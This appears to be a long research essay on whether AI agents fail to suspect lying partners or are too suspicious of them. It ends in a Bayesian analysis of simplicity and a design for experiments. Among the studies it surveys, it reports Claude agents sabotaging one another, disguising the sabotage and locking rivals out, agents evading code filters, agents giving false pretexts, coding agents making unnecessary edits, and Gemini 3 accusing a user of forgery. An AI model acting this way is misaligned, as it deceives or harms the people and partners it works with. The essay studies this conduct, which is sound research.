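The figure for unused evidence overstates the problem. A trace counts if it leaves even one result unused, so an agent that runs more tests has more chances to be counted. Sonnet 4.5 performed best on the tasks but had the highest rate of unused evidence, perhaps because it made the most tool calls. Unused evidence was also more common in the procedural tasks (82 percent of traces) than in those that required the agent to infer something hidden (60 percent), and an agent following a procedure may have little need for some of what it collects.

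The figures on how often agents revise their hypotheses are more relevant. Krishnan, one of the study's senior researchers, says in Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* that an agent refuses to change its hypothesis even when clear evidence counts against it. This is too strong for Sonnet 4.5, which revised its hypothesis in 41 percent of its traces, but it fairly describes many of the other models.

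One trace comes close to showing an agent choose an elaborate explanation. Sonnet 4.5 was trying to identify a molecule from its nuclear magnetic resonance spectrum, in which the size of a signal shows how many hydrogen atoms produced it. The agent proposed an isopropyl ester and simulated its spectrum, which had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum had a signal from only three. The agent wrote that the molecule could not be an isopropyl ester, but then submitted that as its final answer, reasoning that simulations can contain errors.

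The simplest explanation was that the proposed structure was wrong. To keep that structure, the agent had to assume that the simulator was also off by a factor of two. This is almost the reverse of default trust, because the agent doubted a reliable source to protect its own idea. An agent with this habit might accuse an honest scout if it had already decided that the north road was clear.

Most of the recorded failures are less like this. In another trace, Sonnet 4.5 obtained a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the right one, then guessed at structures without using the list. The agent used evidence poorly but did not explain any of it away. The study measures how hypotheses connect to tests and evidence, not how many assumptions each hypothesis contains, so it doesn't show how often agents produce elaborate explanations.

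Ríos-García and colleagues think the cause lies in the models rather than in the scaffolds, the software that passes a model's tool calls and their results back and forth. A model's reasoning ability, measured with separate questions, accounted for 41.4 percent of the explained variation in success, while the choice between two simple scaffolds accounted for 1.5 percent. They also gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run. One or two steps helped in procedural tasks such as training a machine-learning model, but agents identifying ions or molecules improved only when given nearly the whole solution.

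Agents may sometimes fail to revise a belief, or to write the revision down, because their scaffold doesn't require it. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent that planned its own investigation went from hypotheses to tests to evidence, and then to more hypotheses or tests, without ever stating a belief and updating it. When a protocol made the agent tie each change of belief to a piece of evidence, it completed the whole cycle, including the belief updates.

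### Reasoning instead of checking

An agent could also end up with a complicated explanation because it keeps reasoning when it should check its environment. *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied this in early reasoning models that had to fix real software bugs. It defines overthinking as relying too much on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback from the environment. Some agents planned at length and did little, some issued a string of dependent actions without waiting to see whether the first had worked, and some gave up because they predicted failure.

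A model judge scored each run from 0 to 10 for overthinking. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and other models 2.2, and models with higher scores fixed fewer bugs. But more reasoning did not always mean more overthinking. OpenAI's o1 scored 2.77 at low reasoning effort and 2.43 at high. When the high-effort version called tools through a built-in interface instead of writing commands as text, its score fell to 1.05 and the share of bugs it fixed rose from 29.1 to 47.7 percent.

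Those models are well out of date, and the results for newer ones suggest that long reasoning is not the main problem. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave newer agents 200 reports of bugs that someone had already fixed. The right response was to leave the code alone, but the agents changed it in 35 to 65 percent of cases. Many never tried to reproduce the bug. Raising the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4 mini from low to extra high increased the share of correct responses only from 61.5 to 65.8 percent, a difference within the margin of error.

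Instructions made a larger difference. GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone in 60.5 percent of cases when given only the bug report, and in 47.5 percent when told to reproduce the bug and then address it. When it was also told that it could abstain if there was nothing to fix, the figure rose to 88.5 percent. However, this last instruction made agents too passive when an earlier patch had only partly fixed the bug.

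Whoever wrote an outdated bug report was honest, but the code has since changed. The simplest explanation of a bug that no longer appears is that somebody fixed it. Some agents reached that explanation and edited the code anyway, so their error came after they had explained the bug's absence. Others never checked whether the bug still appeared, so they had nothing to explain. A reader can't distinguish these cases from the unnecessary edits alone.

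The length of a reasoning trace also does not show how elaborate an explanation is, since an agent can repeat a simple hypothesis five times or state a very complicated one in a single sentence. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for removable text in the work of six recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Much of what they classify as waste is repetition and padding. In experiments with Kimi-K3, whose reasoning is fully visible, they could remove 41 to 46 percent of it with little loss of performance.

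Newer agents can still reason about something instead of checking it. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes an agent that concluded it couldn't access an online document and gave up before searching for it. A similar agent might work out an explanation for why two scouts disagree when it could have asked one of them for a photograph.

### From puzzles to partners

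These studies make it plausible that agents would be poor at identifying deception, since it is often the single cause of many false reports. A model that uses three hypotheses to explain why three dalpists are rainy might also explain ten false reports from one scout with ten separate excuses, rather than conclude that the scout is lying.

However, these tasks can show only that an agent is poor at finding simple explanations, not whether it is reluctant to suspect someone. In Sun and Saparov's puzzles every statement is true, so the model never has to decide whether to believe a source. The chemistry agents had to interpret instruments, whose readings can be wrong but not deliberately deceptive. The bug reports were false only because they were out of date.

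The long answers in the puzzles also differ from the elaborate explanations at issue here. "Dalpists are rainy" implies everything in the longer answer to that puzzle and also covers gergits that nobody has observed, so the longer answer is at least as likely to be true. Sun and Saparov prefer the general rule because they assume that theories with fewer axioms are more probable. That is reasonable, but a model that stays close to its observations may just be cautious. An agent that invents a timetable for the north road is not being cautious, because the scout's lying would not imply a timetable and the agent has therefore added a claim that could easily be false.

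*Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of abductive reasoning in language models, separates generating hypotheses from selecting among them, and an agent could fail at either. The models Sun and Saparov tested had to generate their own hypotheses. An agent that never comes up with the right hypothesis in a large puzzle might still recognise it in a list, and an agent that doesn't think of deception by its partner might also recognise that explanation if it were listed.

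Researchers could separate a general weakness at finding simple explanations from a reluctance to suspect partners by running the same task with different causes. In one such task, a scout wrongly reports ten roads as clear, and the agent can inspect the footage from the scout's camera. If the scout is lying, the footage shows rocks on every road; if the camera has frozen, it shows the same clear road ten times. Either way, a single cause explains all ten reports. The researchers would not mention lying or faults beforehand. Afterwards they would ask the agent what had happened, and score whether its account explained every report and how many separate causes it used.

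If agents gave piecemeal explanations in both versions, the weakness would be general. If they identified the frozen camera but made ten excuses for the liar, the weakness would be specific to deception. If they did poorly with the camera and worse with the liar, both views would be partly right, and the difference between the versions would show how much deception added to the difficulty.

That difference could arise simply because recognising a lie requires reasoning about what the scout believes and intends. A third version could partly control for this by having the scout sincerely believe an old map and report from it without looking at the footage. An agent that could explain the sincere scout's errors but not the liar's would have trouble with deception in particular rather than with false beliefs in general.

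Varying the number of roads would also test this view. In Sun and Saparov's study, models usually found the simplest explanation when a puzzle was small. If agents have only this general weakness, they should identify the liar when there are two or three roads to consider and start to fail as the number grows. If an agent with few roads to consider recognised a frozen camera but explained away a lie that the footage exposed just as clearly, the general weakness alone would be hard to accept as the explanation.

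## The view that agents already suspect their partners readily

On this view, agents readily suspect their partners of being hostile or dishonest, sometimes too readily. An agent whose scouts disagreed would be more likely to accuse an honest scout than to make excuses for a lying one. No researcher appears to defend this as a general claim about agents, so the position has to be pieced together from separate findings. Alice Blair comes closest in *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* (2025), but her argument concerns a single Google model.

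The best evidence for the view would be false accusations, or accusations that an agent made on too little evidence, because catching a liar does not show that an agent is too suspicious. Some of the findings come from settings where many partners did mislead, so the agents' doubts may have been correct.

### Three agents with incompatible orders

In another of its multi-agent experiments, Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model control over one Python program for four hours. Each copy had an honest order to move the program to a different language, but the orders could not all succeed. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed.

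According to Anthropic, all the models it tested quickly assumed that the other agents were hindering them on purpose. They began to sabotage one another's work while protecting their own. The sabotage grew more aggressive and better disguised, and in many runs one agent ended the conflict by locking the others out.

Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and recorded whether each ended by force, by truce, by passivity (all but one agent gave up) or not at all. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 percent of its episodes, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In some Mythos 5 episodes, one agent first won by force and then reversed what it had done, so a truce does not show that the agents had trusted each other throughout.

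An agent that keeps losing its work could suppose that the system is faulty, that someone else has different instructions, or that someone wants it to fail. The second explanation was correct, and it requires no ill will. The agents' first explanation was too suspicious, but in many of the truces they revised it. They recognised that their instructions conflicted, apologised to each other in notes and asked a human to step in.

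Anthropic gives figures for how the episodes ended, but not for how many agents assumed obstruction or how soon. The claim about suspicion therefore rests on Anthropic's reading of the transcripts. In one excerpt, which is milder than the general description, a Mythos Preview agent considered revoking the other users' access but worried that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", which suggests it was not convinced they were saboteurs.

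Obstruction is also different from deception. At the start, no agent had told another anything false, so deception was not yet a possible explanation. As the conflict escalated, agents began to pass off their own code as a rival's. An agent that suspected deception by then would have been right, but earlier mistaken suspicion had helped cause the deception.

### A game with hidden saboteurs

Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes a game from the AI Village, a project whose agents are built on different companies' models. Each agent has a computer and a memory, and they share a group chat. In this game, twelve agents had to build a role-playing game together. AI Digest, which hosts the project's records, says the exercise lasted nine days.

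Each morning, every agent secretly rolled a die. An agent that rolled a 1 was a saboteur for the day and had to slip a reference to an egg into the game, one that a person could recognise. The agents could call four meetings a day and vote out a suspect until the next morning. With twelve agents, there would be an average of two saboteurs a day, and none on about one day in nine. Before seeing any evidence, an agent should therefore have assumed a one-in-six chance that a given teammate was a saboteur.

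GPT-5 had technical problems on the first day and said little, which made the others wary of it. By the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 was convinced that GPT-5 was a saboteur. It examined the blank spaces in a script GPT-5 had written and read the word EGG into their pattern. All the other agents voted with DeepSeek. GPT-5 was apologetic, although it had never been a saboteur.

In this case the elaborate explanation supported the accusation. Technical trouble explained GPT-5's silence, and ordinary formatting explained the spaces. To find GPT-5 guilty, DeepSeek had to assume that GPT-5 had hidden a message in the spacing of a script, where a person would be unlikely to recognise it and where it might not have counted as an egg. An agent that avoided the deception hypothesis would not have made this accusation, but one that was poor at finding simple explanations might have, so the episode fits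 the second view about as well as the third.

A hidden egg was plausible in this game. The agents built filters to scan new code for egg-related words, and Opus 4.6 got past them by drawing an egg as a shape. Sonnet 4.5 also placed an egg undetected. The same team convicted an innocent agent and missed these two guilty ones. It did catch others, including Opus 4.5, which tried to defend adding omelettes to the game.

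Tekofsky also reports that clumsy agents could look like saboteurs to more competent ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 itself imagined a die roll that had not happened, and Gemini 2.5 bungled a code review. Sperber and colleagues distinguish competence from benevolence, and a teammate who reads such mistakes as sabotage confuses the two. The game's rules encourage this confusion because they make sabotage fairly common and reward agents for finding it.

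### Doubts among office assistants

In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) studied a setting with no announced liar. Four employees of a simulated company have their personal agents divide up the team's work over Slack, a workplace messaging service. Two of the employees, Alice and Carol, have each told a friend in private that they refuse to work with a third, Bob, because of repeated harassment, but one of them has to. Their agents must keep such confidences, but the agent of a fourth employee, Dan, chairs the discussion and keeps asking for reasons. Many of the agents give a false reason, or cite something true that is not the real reason.

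The researchers then examined how often the agents doubted one another. They used 82 runs that had the strictest confidentiality instructions and open-weight models, whose reasoning traces they could read. A model judge read each agent's reasoning, notes and messages, and listed every point where the agent came to believe another was not being truthful.

The judge found 213 such doubts in 60 of the 82 runs. The agents raised and then dismissed 26. Of the remaining 187, they held 93 as firm conclusions and 94 as suspicions. About half of the 187 concerned a misrepresentation of the record, such as an agent presenting a division of work as agreed when nobody had agreed to it. Another 46 concerned false claims an agent made about its own situation, and 27 concerned pretexts.

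The doubts about pretexts are the most relevant to whether agents avoid the deception hypothesis. One common trigger was an excuse that was too easy to work around. If a colleague refuses a whole project because the first meeting clashes with another appointment, moving the meeting would solve the problem, so the agent infers that the clash cannot be the real reason. In one run, Carol's agent decided that Alice's agent was exaggerating a scheduling problem and replied with a list of times when Alice was free. These agents concluded that the excuse was insincere, a simple explanation that was often right, rather than inventing a complicated timetable to make the excuse work.

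Agents voiced 62 percent of their doubts openly on Slack and raised another 18 percent only with their own employee. They gave no visible sign of the other 20 percent. A researcher who read only the public messages would have missed more than a third of the doubts.

The judge did not know which statements were true, so the count shows what agents believed, not whether they were right. This matters because deception was common. In runs of the same setting with seven of the models, 28 percent of Alice's and Carol's agents made false claims and another 41 percent misled others with true statements. Of the 187 doubts, 134 were about those two employees' agents and 50 were about Dan's and Bob's, which had no such secret to protect but could still have misstated what someone had said. It is hard to call the agents too suspicious without knowing how many of the doubts were mistaken.

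The setting also encouraged doubt. The researchers told Dan's agent to ask for "the actual obstacle" whenever someone turned down a task, which implies that the first reason given may not be the real one. Dan's agent had 62 doubts, more than any other agent. Alice's and Carol's agents had a different cause for suspicion, because each was hiding a reason of its own. In 62 of the 82 runs, at least one of them considered whether the other employee was also avoiding Bob.

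Bob's agent had neither advantage, and it was much less suspicious. Taraz and colleagues looked at its reasoning in 70 runs with a milder confidentiality instruction. In 38 of these, neither Alice's nor Carol's agent had clearly disclosed that Bob was the problem. Bob's agent explicitly considered the possibility in only 8 of the 38 and had dismissed it by the end in 6 of those. Typically, it checked Bob's past messages with the two women, found them friendly and dropped the idea, even though it was correct every time. Agents in the same office could therefore be quick to doubt a weak excuse and still fail to work out the real reason.

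### Buyers who distrust sellers once and tolerate them later

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, tested buyers who had good reason to be suspicious. Copies of GPT-5.1 traded in a market for credence goods, which are services such as car repair where only the seller knows what the buyer needs. Each market had four sellers and four buyers. A buyer's problem was equally likely to be small or large. A cheap repair cost the seller 2 and fixed only a small problem, while an expensive one cost 6 and fixed either kind. The buyer received 10 if the repair worked and nothing if it failed, and paid the seller either way. A buyer who did not trade received 1.6.

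In the basic version, a seller could do the cheap repair whatever the problem was and charge for the expensive one. In single-round markets, buyers avoided almost all sellers. The exceptions were sellers that the researchers had told to maximise the joint payoff, and these charged very little.

The prices show how much suspicion this takes. Sellers with no stated objective asked for about 5 for the cheap repair and 8 for the expensive one. At those prices:

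- An honest seller would leave the buyer with 3.5 on average, since the buyer gains 5 when the problem is small and 2 when it is large.
- A cheating seller would leave the buyer with an average loss of 3, since the buyer gains 2 when the problem is small and loses 8 when it is large.

A buyer who cares only about the average payoff should therefore refuse to buy if the chance of cheating is above roughly 30 percent. These sellers intended to cheat every time, so the buyers were right to refuse.

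In a second version, sellers had to charge for the repair they actually carried out, and the buyers' choices looked less like suspicion. All the buyers accepted sellers who charged about 4 for the cheap repair and 7 for the expensive one. Those sellers made a profit of 2 on the cheap repair and 1 on the expensive one, so they had a reason to choose the cheap repair every time. No buyer accepted sellers who charged about 5 and 9, although these sellers made the same profit on both repairs and had nothing to gain from choosing the wrong one. Erlei and Meub write that buyers did not trust such indifferent sellers to be honest, but a suspicious buyer would surely worry more about the sellers who profited from cheating. The researchers' broader conclusion, that buyers look mainly at price and not at incentives, fits both results better.

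When the same agents traded for 16 rounds, the apparent distrust faded. Sellers lowered their prices, and in markets where the researchers had told sellers to maximise their own payoff, almost all buyers took part from the fourth round on. The sellers still intended to use the cheap repair for nearly every large problem. Their diagnoses were always correct, so under the rules a repair could fail only if the seller had cheated.

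Buyers kept coming back even when they could recognise individual sellers. In those markets, the four buyers together earned about $55 over the 16 rounds, but would have earned $102 by staying away. When sellers had no stated objective, however, being recognisable reduced their cheating somewhat, and the buyers earned more.

The buyers may have known they were being cheated and accepted it because the service was cheap. That would have made sense at a price below about 3.4, but they paid about 4.1 in the markets where they lost out. Their choices show that they did not act on the fraud, but give little evidence of how they explained the failed repairs. The study therefore gives only limited support to the idea that agents readily suspect their partners.

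### True facts mistaken for tricks

Some of the clearest false accusations come from ordinary conversations about the date. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 a day before its November 2025 release. In Karpathy's own account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, the model refused to believe that the year was 2025 and kept inventing reasons why he must be tricking it. When he showed it articles and images, it accused him of generating them with AI and listed supposed giveaways in real Wikipedia entries. Karpathy then realised that he had not switched on the model's search tool. Once he did, the model searched and accepted that he had been right.

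The simplest explanation was that the model's knowledge was out of date, since language models learn from text that ends before their release. That one assumption explains the date, the articles and the images. To believe it was being deceived, the model had to assume that Karpathy had forged each new item and had some reason to do so. Deception was therefore the more elaborate explanation, whereas it is the simpler one when an agent makes ten excuses for a lying scout.

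The episode also shows why a suspicion of deception can be hard to dispel. Anything a lying partner offers as proof may be part of the lie, so the model could settle the question only with evidence it found independently, not with more evidence from Karpathy.

An earlier model blamed the same anomaly on a fault. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, an April 2025 post on Google's developer forum, a user quotes the model's reasoning about some dates in 2025. The model called the dates odd, but "likely just a system clock issue on the user's machine". It was also wrong, but its explanation was simple and it accused nobody.

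Blair's case lies in between, because Gemini 3 constructed a fairly elaborate explanation but did not accuse her of lying. She asked it to edit a newsletter about recent events in AI, and its reasoning treated her reporting as fiction set in an imagined future and GPT-5 as an invented model. It then returned the edits she wanted without mentioning any of this. Blair also reports that it often put the chance that it was in a simulated environment above 99 percent. She suspects that training on too many evaluations led it to expect one everywhere. A commenter on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* wonders whether the cause is training to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads.

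*AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident*, a related report from the AI Village, describes Gemini 2.5 Pro spiralling into false beliefs that its environment was bugged or "hostile". The model seems to have moved between two quite different explanations, a fault in the environment and hostile intent.

All of these accounts concern Google models from 2025, and people shared them because they were strange. They show that a model can make a false accusation in an ordinary conversation, but not how often this happens or whether newer models still do it. Karpathy also thought he might have been using an early version with outdated instructions.

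### Whether the suspicion carries over to quiet cooperation

A defender of default trust can reply that most of these settings give agents reason to be suspicious. In the AI Village, the rules said that some teammates would be saboteurs. In Anthropic's experiment, each agent had rivals that were undoing its work. The buyers knew that sellers could cheat, and Dan's agent had instructions to look for the real reasons behind people's excuses. In Levine's terms these are all triggers, and agents could respond to them while still trusting a partner who gives no such signal. Anthropic's scripted-scout test supports this reply, because models with no warning and no open conflict often kept relying on a scout that lied to them.

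The conversations about the date are harder to explain in this way, because nobody had mentioned a trick and there was no conflict. In each of them, though, the user's claim contradicted a belief the model already held firmly. A scout's report about a road the agent has never seen doesn't contradict anything the agent firmly believes. An agent might therefore believe a scout who is lying about the road, even if it would accuse a user who is right about the year. It would suspect partners who challenge its beliefs or block its work, but trust those who only supply information it lacks.

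A version of Anthropic's experiment without open conflict could test this. An agent on a friendly team would find that a colleague's update had overwritten its file on one occasion. The cause would be a conflicting order to the colleague in some runs, a failure of the software that merges their work in others, and sabotage by the colleague in the rest. The file history would contain enough evidence to tell these apart. If agents blamed the colleague when the software was at fault, their readiness to suspect partners would extend to friendly cooperation. If they blamed the software even when the history pointed to sabotage, the suspicion in Anthropic's original experiment would seem to result from open conflict.

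## When deception is the simpler explanation

Anyone who claims that agents favour elaborate explanations over deception assumes that deception is the simpler and better explanation. Whether it is simpler depends on what one counts. The probability that the partner is lying depends on how common liars are and how many of the partner's reports have proved wrong.

### Three senses of "simple"

An explanation can be simple because it makes few assumptions, because it takes few words to state, or because it was likely before the evidence came in. An explanation that is simple in one sense may not be simple in the others.

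There is more than one way to count assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* contrasts the number and conciseness of a theory's principles with the number of kinds of thing it postulates, and notes that reducing one often increases the other. When astronomers proposed Neptune, which nobody could then observe directly, they added an object but avoided complicating the laws of motion. Similarly, explaining ten false reports by a lie adds an intent to deceive but avoids a more complicated account of the errors.

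Most philosophers who invoke Occam's razor count kinds of things rather than individual things. By that count, ten honest mistakes are no worse than one, while a lie introduces a new kind of cause. But there is also a reason to count individuals. Suppose one unseen planet would explain the irregularities in another planet's orbit. Two unseen planets could also explain them, but only if they happened to move in a way that imitated one, which is unlikely. Similarly, ten independent mistakes would all have to occur, by chance, in the reports where they would hurt the convoy most.

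Inference to the best explanation means accepting the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence if it were true. A lie meets that standard better than an elaborate explanation that relies on coincidence.

*Ockham's Razor* (Sober, 2026), an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes a similar dispute about chimpanzees. When experimenters take food away on seeing or hearing a chimpanzee reach for it, chimpanzees switch to behaviour that the experimenters can't see. They may understand what the experimenters see, or they may only have learned which behaviour works. Sceptics prefer the second explanation because it does not require chimpanzees to represent other minds. Their opponents reply that it needs a different ad hoc account for each experiment, while mind reading explains them all. Both sides appeal to parsimony. An agent faces much the same choice when it has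 to explain a partner's behaviour either by a single lie or by many separate excuses.

The number of words is the least useful measure of simplicity because it depends on the language. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes this point about equations, which can be simple in one coordinate system and complicated in another. If convoy crews had a single word for a road that opens only at certain hours, the timetable explanation would be as short as the explanation that a partner lied, but that wouldn't make it any more likely.

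The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed giving simpler laws of nature a higher prior probability, which is the probability assigned before seeing the evidence. Karl Popper objected that this can contradict the rules of probability. A straight line is a parabola whose squared term is zero, so "the law is a straight line" cannot be more probable than "the law is a parabola". Similarly, "the scout lies about every road" is simple, but it cannot be more probable than "the scout lies about at least one road".

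Simplicity is therefore a guide to truth only when there is reason to expect it to be one in the particular case. Sober has argued that appeals to parsimony depend on assumptions about the subject matter. In *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, Huemer (2009) reaches a compatible conclusion about philosophy. He finds that none of four accounts of why parsimony helps in empirical science carries over naturally to two well-known philosophical debates. For the convoy, the relevant assumptions are about how often scouts lie and how often honest scouts are wrong.

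### Bayes' rule on the north road

Bayes' rule combines these assumptions with the evidence:

P(explanation | evidence) = P(evidence | explanation) × P(explanation) ÷ P(evidence)

P(explanation) is the prior, and P(evidence | explanation) is the chance of seeing the evidence if the explanation is true. P(evidence) is the sum of P(evidence | explanation) × P(explanation) over all the explanations under consideration. We can put the chance that the scout is lying at 2 percent even though the scout is either lying or not. As Fowlie (2026) explains in *It's all in your head*, such a probability expresses a rational degree of belief given limited information and does not require anything in the world to be random.

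In an invented example, the other scouts have contradicted every report from one scout so far. The example assumes that, under each explanation, one contradiction does not make the next more or less likely.

| Explanation | Prior | Chance of each contradiction | After one | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest partner who is sometimes mistaken | 97.9% | 5% | 79% | 23% | 2% |
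| Liar | 2% | 60% | 19% | 68% | 79% |
| Unknown special rule | 0.1% | 100% | 2% | 9% | 18% |

After one contradiction, the products are 0.979 × 0.05 = 0.04895 for the honest partner, 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012 for the liar and 0.001 × 1 = 0.001 for the rule. They add up to 0.06195, and the liar's share of that is about 19 percent.

At this point an honest mistake is about four times as likely as a lie, so an agent that excuses the scout is reasoning well. A liar is 12 times as likely as an honest partner to produce a contradiction, so each further contradiction multiplies the odds of a lie against an honest mistake by 12. After two contradictions, a lie is the most likely explanation, but an accusation would still be wrong about a third of the time. After three, an honest mistake is very unlikely.

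The prior can change which explanation is most likely. Suppose liars are much rarer, with a prior of 0.1 percent, and the prior for an honest partner is 99.8 percent. After two contradictions, the probability of a lie is 9 percent and that of a special rule is 26 percent. A third contradiction would raise these to 16 and 75 percent, so the agent would be right to prefer the special rule. In the AI Village's sabotage game, by contrast, each teammate had a one-in-six chance of being a saboteur. With that prior and the other chances in the table, a single contradiction would raise the probability of a lie to 70 percent.

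The table leaves out the possibility that the camera is broken. Suppose the agent also gives a prior of 2 percent to a camera fault that causes contradictions 60 percent of the time, and lowers the honest partner's prior to match. After three contradictions, the lie and the fault each have a probability of 44 percent. The pattern suggests that the false reports have a common cause, but Sober distinguishes evidence that a common cause exists from evidence about what it is. The direction of the errors could help the agent tell a lie from a fault. If a fault's errors are equally likely to help or harm the convoy and a liar's errors always harm it, three harmful errors favour the lie by eight to one.

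Leaving out an explanation can have a much larger effect. In *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his textbook *Probability Theory* (2003), the physicist E. T. Jaynes discusses a report that a woman guessed 9,410 of 37,100 cards correctly, when chance predicts about 7,420. If telepathy and chance are the only explanations considered, telepathy is almost certain. Jaynes then adds other explanations, from innocent recording errors to fraud, which he groups as "deception". Each would account for the score about as well as telepathy, and he considers each more likely before seeing the score. A more remarkable score would be stronger evidence for one of these added explanations.

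An agent that never suspects its partner of lying could make the same mistake as someone who considers only telepathy and chance. If we remove the liar from the table and the honest partner's prior rises to 99.9 percent, the probability of the special rule reaches 89 percent after three contradictions. The agent would weigh its remaining explanations correctly and still settle on the elaborate one, as the default-trust view would predict.

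### Explanations that fit everything

Unlike the lie, the special rule predicts every contradiction, but its prior is so low that after three contradictions it is still much less probable than the lie. An agent should give any one such rule a low prior because it can usually invent a rule to fit whatever has happened.

Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.8 percent to the idea that some hidden rule determines which reports fail. Three reports can fail or hold up in eight patterns. If there is one rule for each pattern and the agent has no reason to favour any of them, each rule starts at 0.1 percent. Three contradictions rule out seven of the eight rules, but the one that fits still started at only 0.1 percent. With ten reports there would be 1,024 patterns, and each rule would start below a thousandth of a percent.

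The agent could instead keep the general idea at 0.8 percent and give it a one-in-eight chance of producing this pattern, with the same result. Either way, flexibility makes the explanation less probable. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) states the general principle that a model able to generate many data sets cannot assign a high probability to all of them. The agent makes an error if it chooses the rule after seeing the reports and then treats it as if it had been likely beforehand.

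Fowlie demonstrates the same effect with a falling object. One law describes its height using a starting speed and a constant acceleration. A more flexible law also lets the acceleration change, so it can fit any set of measurements at least as well. But four measurements favour the simpler law by about 120 to 1, because the flexible law spread its predictions over many paths the object did not take. If one expects from the start that any change in acceleration will be tiny, however, the two laws predict nearly the same thing and the measurements favour neither. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) notes that giving simpler models a higher prior can add a second effect. An agent that does so should be careful not to penalise the same complexity twice.

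The hypothesis that a scout is lying can be just as flexible as one that posits a hidden rule. If other scouts contradict the report, the hypothesis fits, and if they confirm it, the scout may be telling the truth to win trust, or they may all be in it together. A hypothesis can be this flexible even if it takes few words to state. *Bayesian Matrix Decomposition and Applications* (2023) points out that a model with a single parameter may fit a wide variety of data, while one with many parameters may fit very little. Gemini 3 stretched the deception hypothesis in this way when it treated each new proof of the date as another forgery.

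In the table, a liar's reports fail 60 percent of the time, which limits how well lying can explain repeated contradictions. After six contradictions in a row, the special rule becomes more probable than the lie. An agent could still favour the lie by assuming that this particular scout always lies, which would make three contradictions certain. But if the agent initially treated every failure rate for a liar's reports as equally likely, the chance of three contradictions would be only one in four.

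Even careful reasoning can lead to suspicion of an honest partner. Jaynes recalls that when he and a colleague reported a new method for analysing signals, the improvement was so large that other researchers at first thought it more likely that the two were charlatans than that the claims were true. They won people over by distributing free programs that doubters could use to check the claims on data they chose.

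### Error before malice

Hanlon's razor is the advice to blame stupidity before malice when stupidity is enough to explain an error. Ballantyne and Ditto (2021), in *Hanlon’s Razor*, restrict it to errors that either stupidity or malice could plausibly explain. They use "stupidity" broadly, to include missing information, lapses of attention and being misled by someone else. For the convoy, this means ruling out a mistake or a bad map before accusing the scout of lying.

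The case for the razor rests partly on evidence that people are too ready to see bad motives. In the experiments that Ballantyne and Ditto review, people tended to attribute self-interest to their opponents and to expect others to act on the worst motive they might have. The razor could make such people more accurate by countering this tendency. It would make an agent that trusts by default less accurate, because that agent already suspects too little.

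Ballantyne and Ditto also consider whether the razor is good advice because it makes people more charitable, and so more cooperative, even when it does not make them more accurate. Greater cooperation might be a reason for an agent to withhold an accusation, but it is not a reason to believe that its partner is honest.

An agent that follows the razor makes fewer false accusations but misses more lies, and a dishonest partner can exploit this by pretending to be incompetent. For example, a lying scout could apologise after every bad report and say it had misread the map.

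The advice also applies only while error is an adequate explanation. In the example, an honest scout's report is contradicted one time in 20, so a mistake can explain a single contradiction. Three in a row would happen only one time in 8,000, unless the mistakes shared a cause, such as an old map. Without such a cause, the razor no longer gives the agent a reason to dismiss deception.

### What an experiment must fix in advance

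Before researchers can call an agent's explanation too elaborate, they need to settle the following:

- Which explanations are in competition. The list should include faults, mistakes and hidden rules as well as lies, and no two entries should overlap.
- How many contradictions the agent had seen when it gave its explanation.
- How likely each cause was to produce that evidence. Researchers who script the scouts can set these chances, but the agent also needs some way to learn how often an honest scout is wrong.
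- How to count assumptions, including whether three mistakes count as one assumption or three. Researchers should decide this before they read the agents' answers.
- What prior it is fair to expect the agent to have for a lie.

The prior for a liar is the hardest value to set in a silent design. Telling the agent how common liars are would warn it about them, and the fact that every episode contains a liar does not mean the agent should have expected one. Researchers can instead calculate the lowest prior at which a lie is still the most probable explanation. With the table's other chances, and the special rule at 0.1 percent, that minimum is about 8 percent after one contradiction, 0.7 percent after two and 0.5 percent after three. Using three contradictions instead of one therefore allows a much weaker assumption about how common liars are.

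Simplicity is a reason to prefer one explanation only if its rivals fit the evidence equally well. The biologist Kent Holsinger, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, considers such cases comparatively rare. If a lie would explain the direction of the errors and the agent's account doesn't, the account may be poor without being elaborate.

Researchers should also distinguish an agent that does not mention lying from one that rules it out. Sober calls the corresponding principles a razor of silence and a razor of denial. An agent that attributes a contradiction to a mistake, and says nothing more about the scout, has left out an unnecessary assumption. If it adds that the scout is certainly not lying, it makes a further claim that needs evidence.

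## Whether suspicion is absent, dropped or not acted on

An agent that follows a lying scout down a blocked road has behaved credulously, but it need not have believed the scout. Its suspicion can fail at three points, and each should look different in a reasoning trace:

- Suspicion is absent if the agent never considers a lie. Its trace might read, "The reports on the north road conflict, so conditions there must be changing."
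- Suspicion is dropped if the agent considers a lie and rejects it: "The first scout could be lying, but it was right yesterday, so it probably misread the map."
- Suspicion is not acted on if the agent still thinks the scout is lying when it decides: "The first scout is probably lying, but we are late and the north road is shorter."

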